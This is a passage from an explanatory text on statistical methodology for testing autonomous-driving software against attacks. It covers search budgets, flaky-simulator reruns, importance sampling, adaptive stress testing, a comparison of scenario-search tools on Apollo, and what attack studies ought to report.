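A search budget is the number of attempts or amount of computing time a tester allows for finding a harmful attack. If a tester draws 1,000 attacks at random and none works, the tester can use the formula for zero failures to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of the possible attacks are harmful. If there are a million possible attacks, almost 3,000 could still be harmful, and a real attacker does not have to choose at random. A failed search is therefore evidence that harmful attacks are hard to find with that method and budget, but it cannot prove that none exist.

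Searches can also produce false successes. Suppose a car crashes in 10% of drives without any attack, and a tester tries 50 useless attacks once each. The chance that at least one appears to work is 99.5%. The tester should therefore rerun the best candidates with new seeds and report only the new results.

In the Apollo experiments, Huai and colleagues took 658 scenarios that had ended in a collision and reran each one nine times. Between 86% and 91% of the collisions recurred in any one rerun, but only 471 (72%) recurred in all nine. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) likewise found that inconsistent outcomes were common in two simulators and could significantly affect automated test results.

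Huai and colleagues recorded the messages that reached the planner and replayed them, which reproduced the faulty plan in all 658 cases. Replay helps find and fix faults in the planner, but because it is an open-loop test, it cannot show whether a corrected planner would complete the drive safely.

Results should also include the resources an attack requires. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the resources needed to develop an attack separately from those needed for each attempt, and counting failed attempts. An attack that works 5% of the time needs 20 attempts on average to succeed. That might deter an attacker who has to break into a car each time, but is less of an obstacle to one who alters a road sign, because every passing car is another attempt.

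### Finding rare failures

Ordinary random testing is very slow when failures are rare. To estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% of its value, a tester needs about a million drives. Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous situations more common in the test and then correcting for it. If p(x) is the probability of situation x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate from n drives is

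(1/n) · Σ fᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if drive i fails and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary drives, but the tester makes it happen in half of the simulated ones. Each failure with a pedestrian then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. If 200 of 1,000 simulated drives fail, all of them with a pedestrian, the estimated failure rate in ordinary driving is 0.04%, with a standard error of about 6% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need about 625,000 drives for the same precision.

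Importance sampling has to correct its estimates for how often each situation occurs on the road. Traffic records can provide this for pedestrians but not for attacks, because an attacker's choices have no natural frequency. The method can therefore estimate how often a given attack would cause a crash in ordinary traffic, but not how often someone would attempt it.

Adaptive stress testing searches for a failure instead of estimating the failure rate. At each step, a search algorithm chooses disturbances, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. It receives a reward for causing a failure, and the reward is larger when the sequence of events is more probable. Engineers can then examine the most likely way for the system to fail.

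Other search methods also look for failures without estimating how common they are. Huai and colleagues used eight of them to create scenarios for Apollo in the same simulator:

| Search method | Scenarios | Collisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BehAVExplor | 277 | 214 | 77% |
| SAMOTA | 164 | 93 | 57% |
| DriveFuzz | 300 | 115 | 38% |
| AV-FUZZER | 354 | 99 | 28% |
| DeepCollision | 455 | 56 | 12% |
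| Decictor | 301 | 11 | 3.7% |
| scenoRITA | 1,440 | 27 | 1.9% |
| DoppelTest | 2,867 | 43 | 1.5% |

Apollo crashed in 1.5% to 77% of scenarios, depending on the search method, so none of these figures is its crash rate on a road. The figures also don't show which method is better, because many of the collisions one method finds may be near-copies of each other, and the table does not include computing time. A tester who reports a crash rate from such a search has to name the method and its search budget.

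### What another team needs to know

Gu and colleagues propose that studies of latency attacks report the threat model, the computing cost, the baseline, the effect on the whole system, and any defenses in place. A closed-loop driving test needs a somewhat longer list:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Threat model | What the attacker knows and can change, the perturbation budget, preparation time and number of attempts |
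| Clean baseline | Repeated runs without an attack, on the same routes and with the same seeds |
| Hardware and software | The computer and its load, and the versions of the simulator and driving software |
| Clock mode | Whether the world waits for the software, and any delay added to make up for this |
| Speed | The vehicle's speed when the attack begins, and how hard it can brake |
| Runs | The number of routes, the runs per route, and any runs left out |
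| Attack timing | When the attack starts and ends, which frames it alters, and how the attacker chose them |
| System-level outcome | Collisions, traffic violations and route completion for each run |

Software versions matter because simulators have faults. Osikowicz and colleagues used CARLA 0.9.15, which they note has a known problem with collision detection. This problem may explain part of the variation in their collision counts. For timing attacks, Gu and colleagues also recommend reporting a count of the work involved, such as the number of boxes that enter non-maximum suppression, because times measured on different computers are hard to compare.

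Researchers need more than averages to compare results. An average driving score of 50 could come from ten mediocre drives, or from five perfect drives and five that ended almost immediately. If researchers publish the seed, infractions and route completion for every run, another team can calculate confidence intervals and check whether its own results fall within the same range, even if it cannot reproduce any drive exactly.
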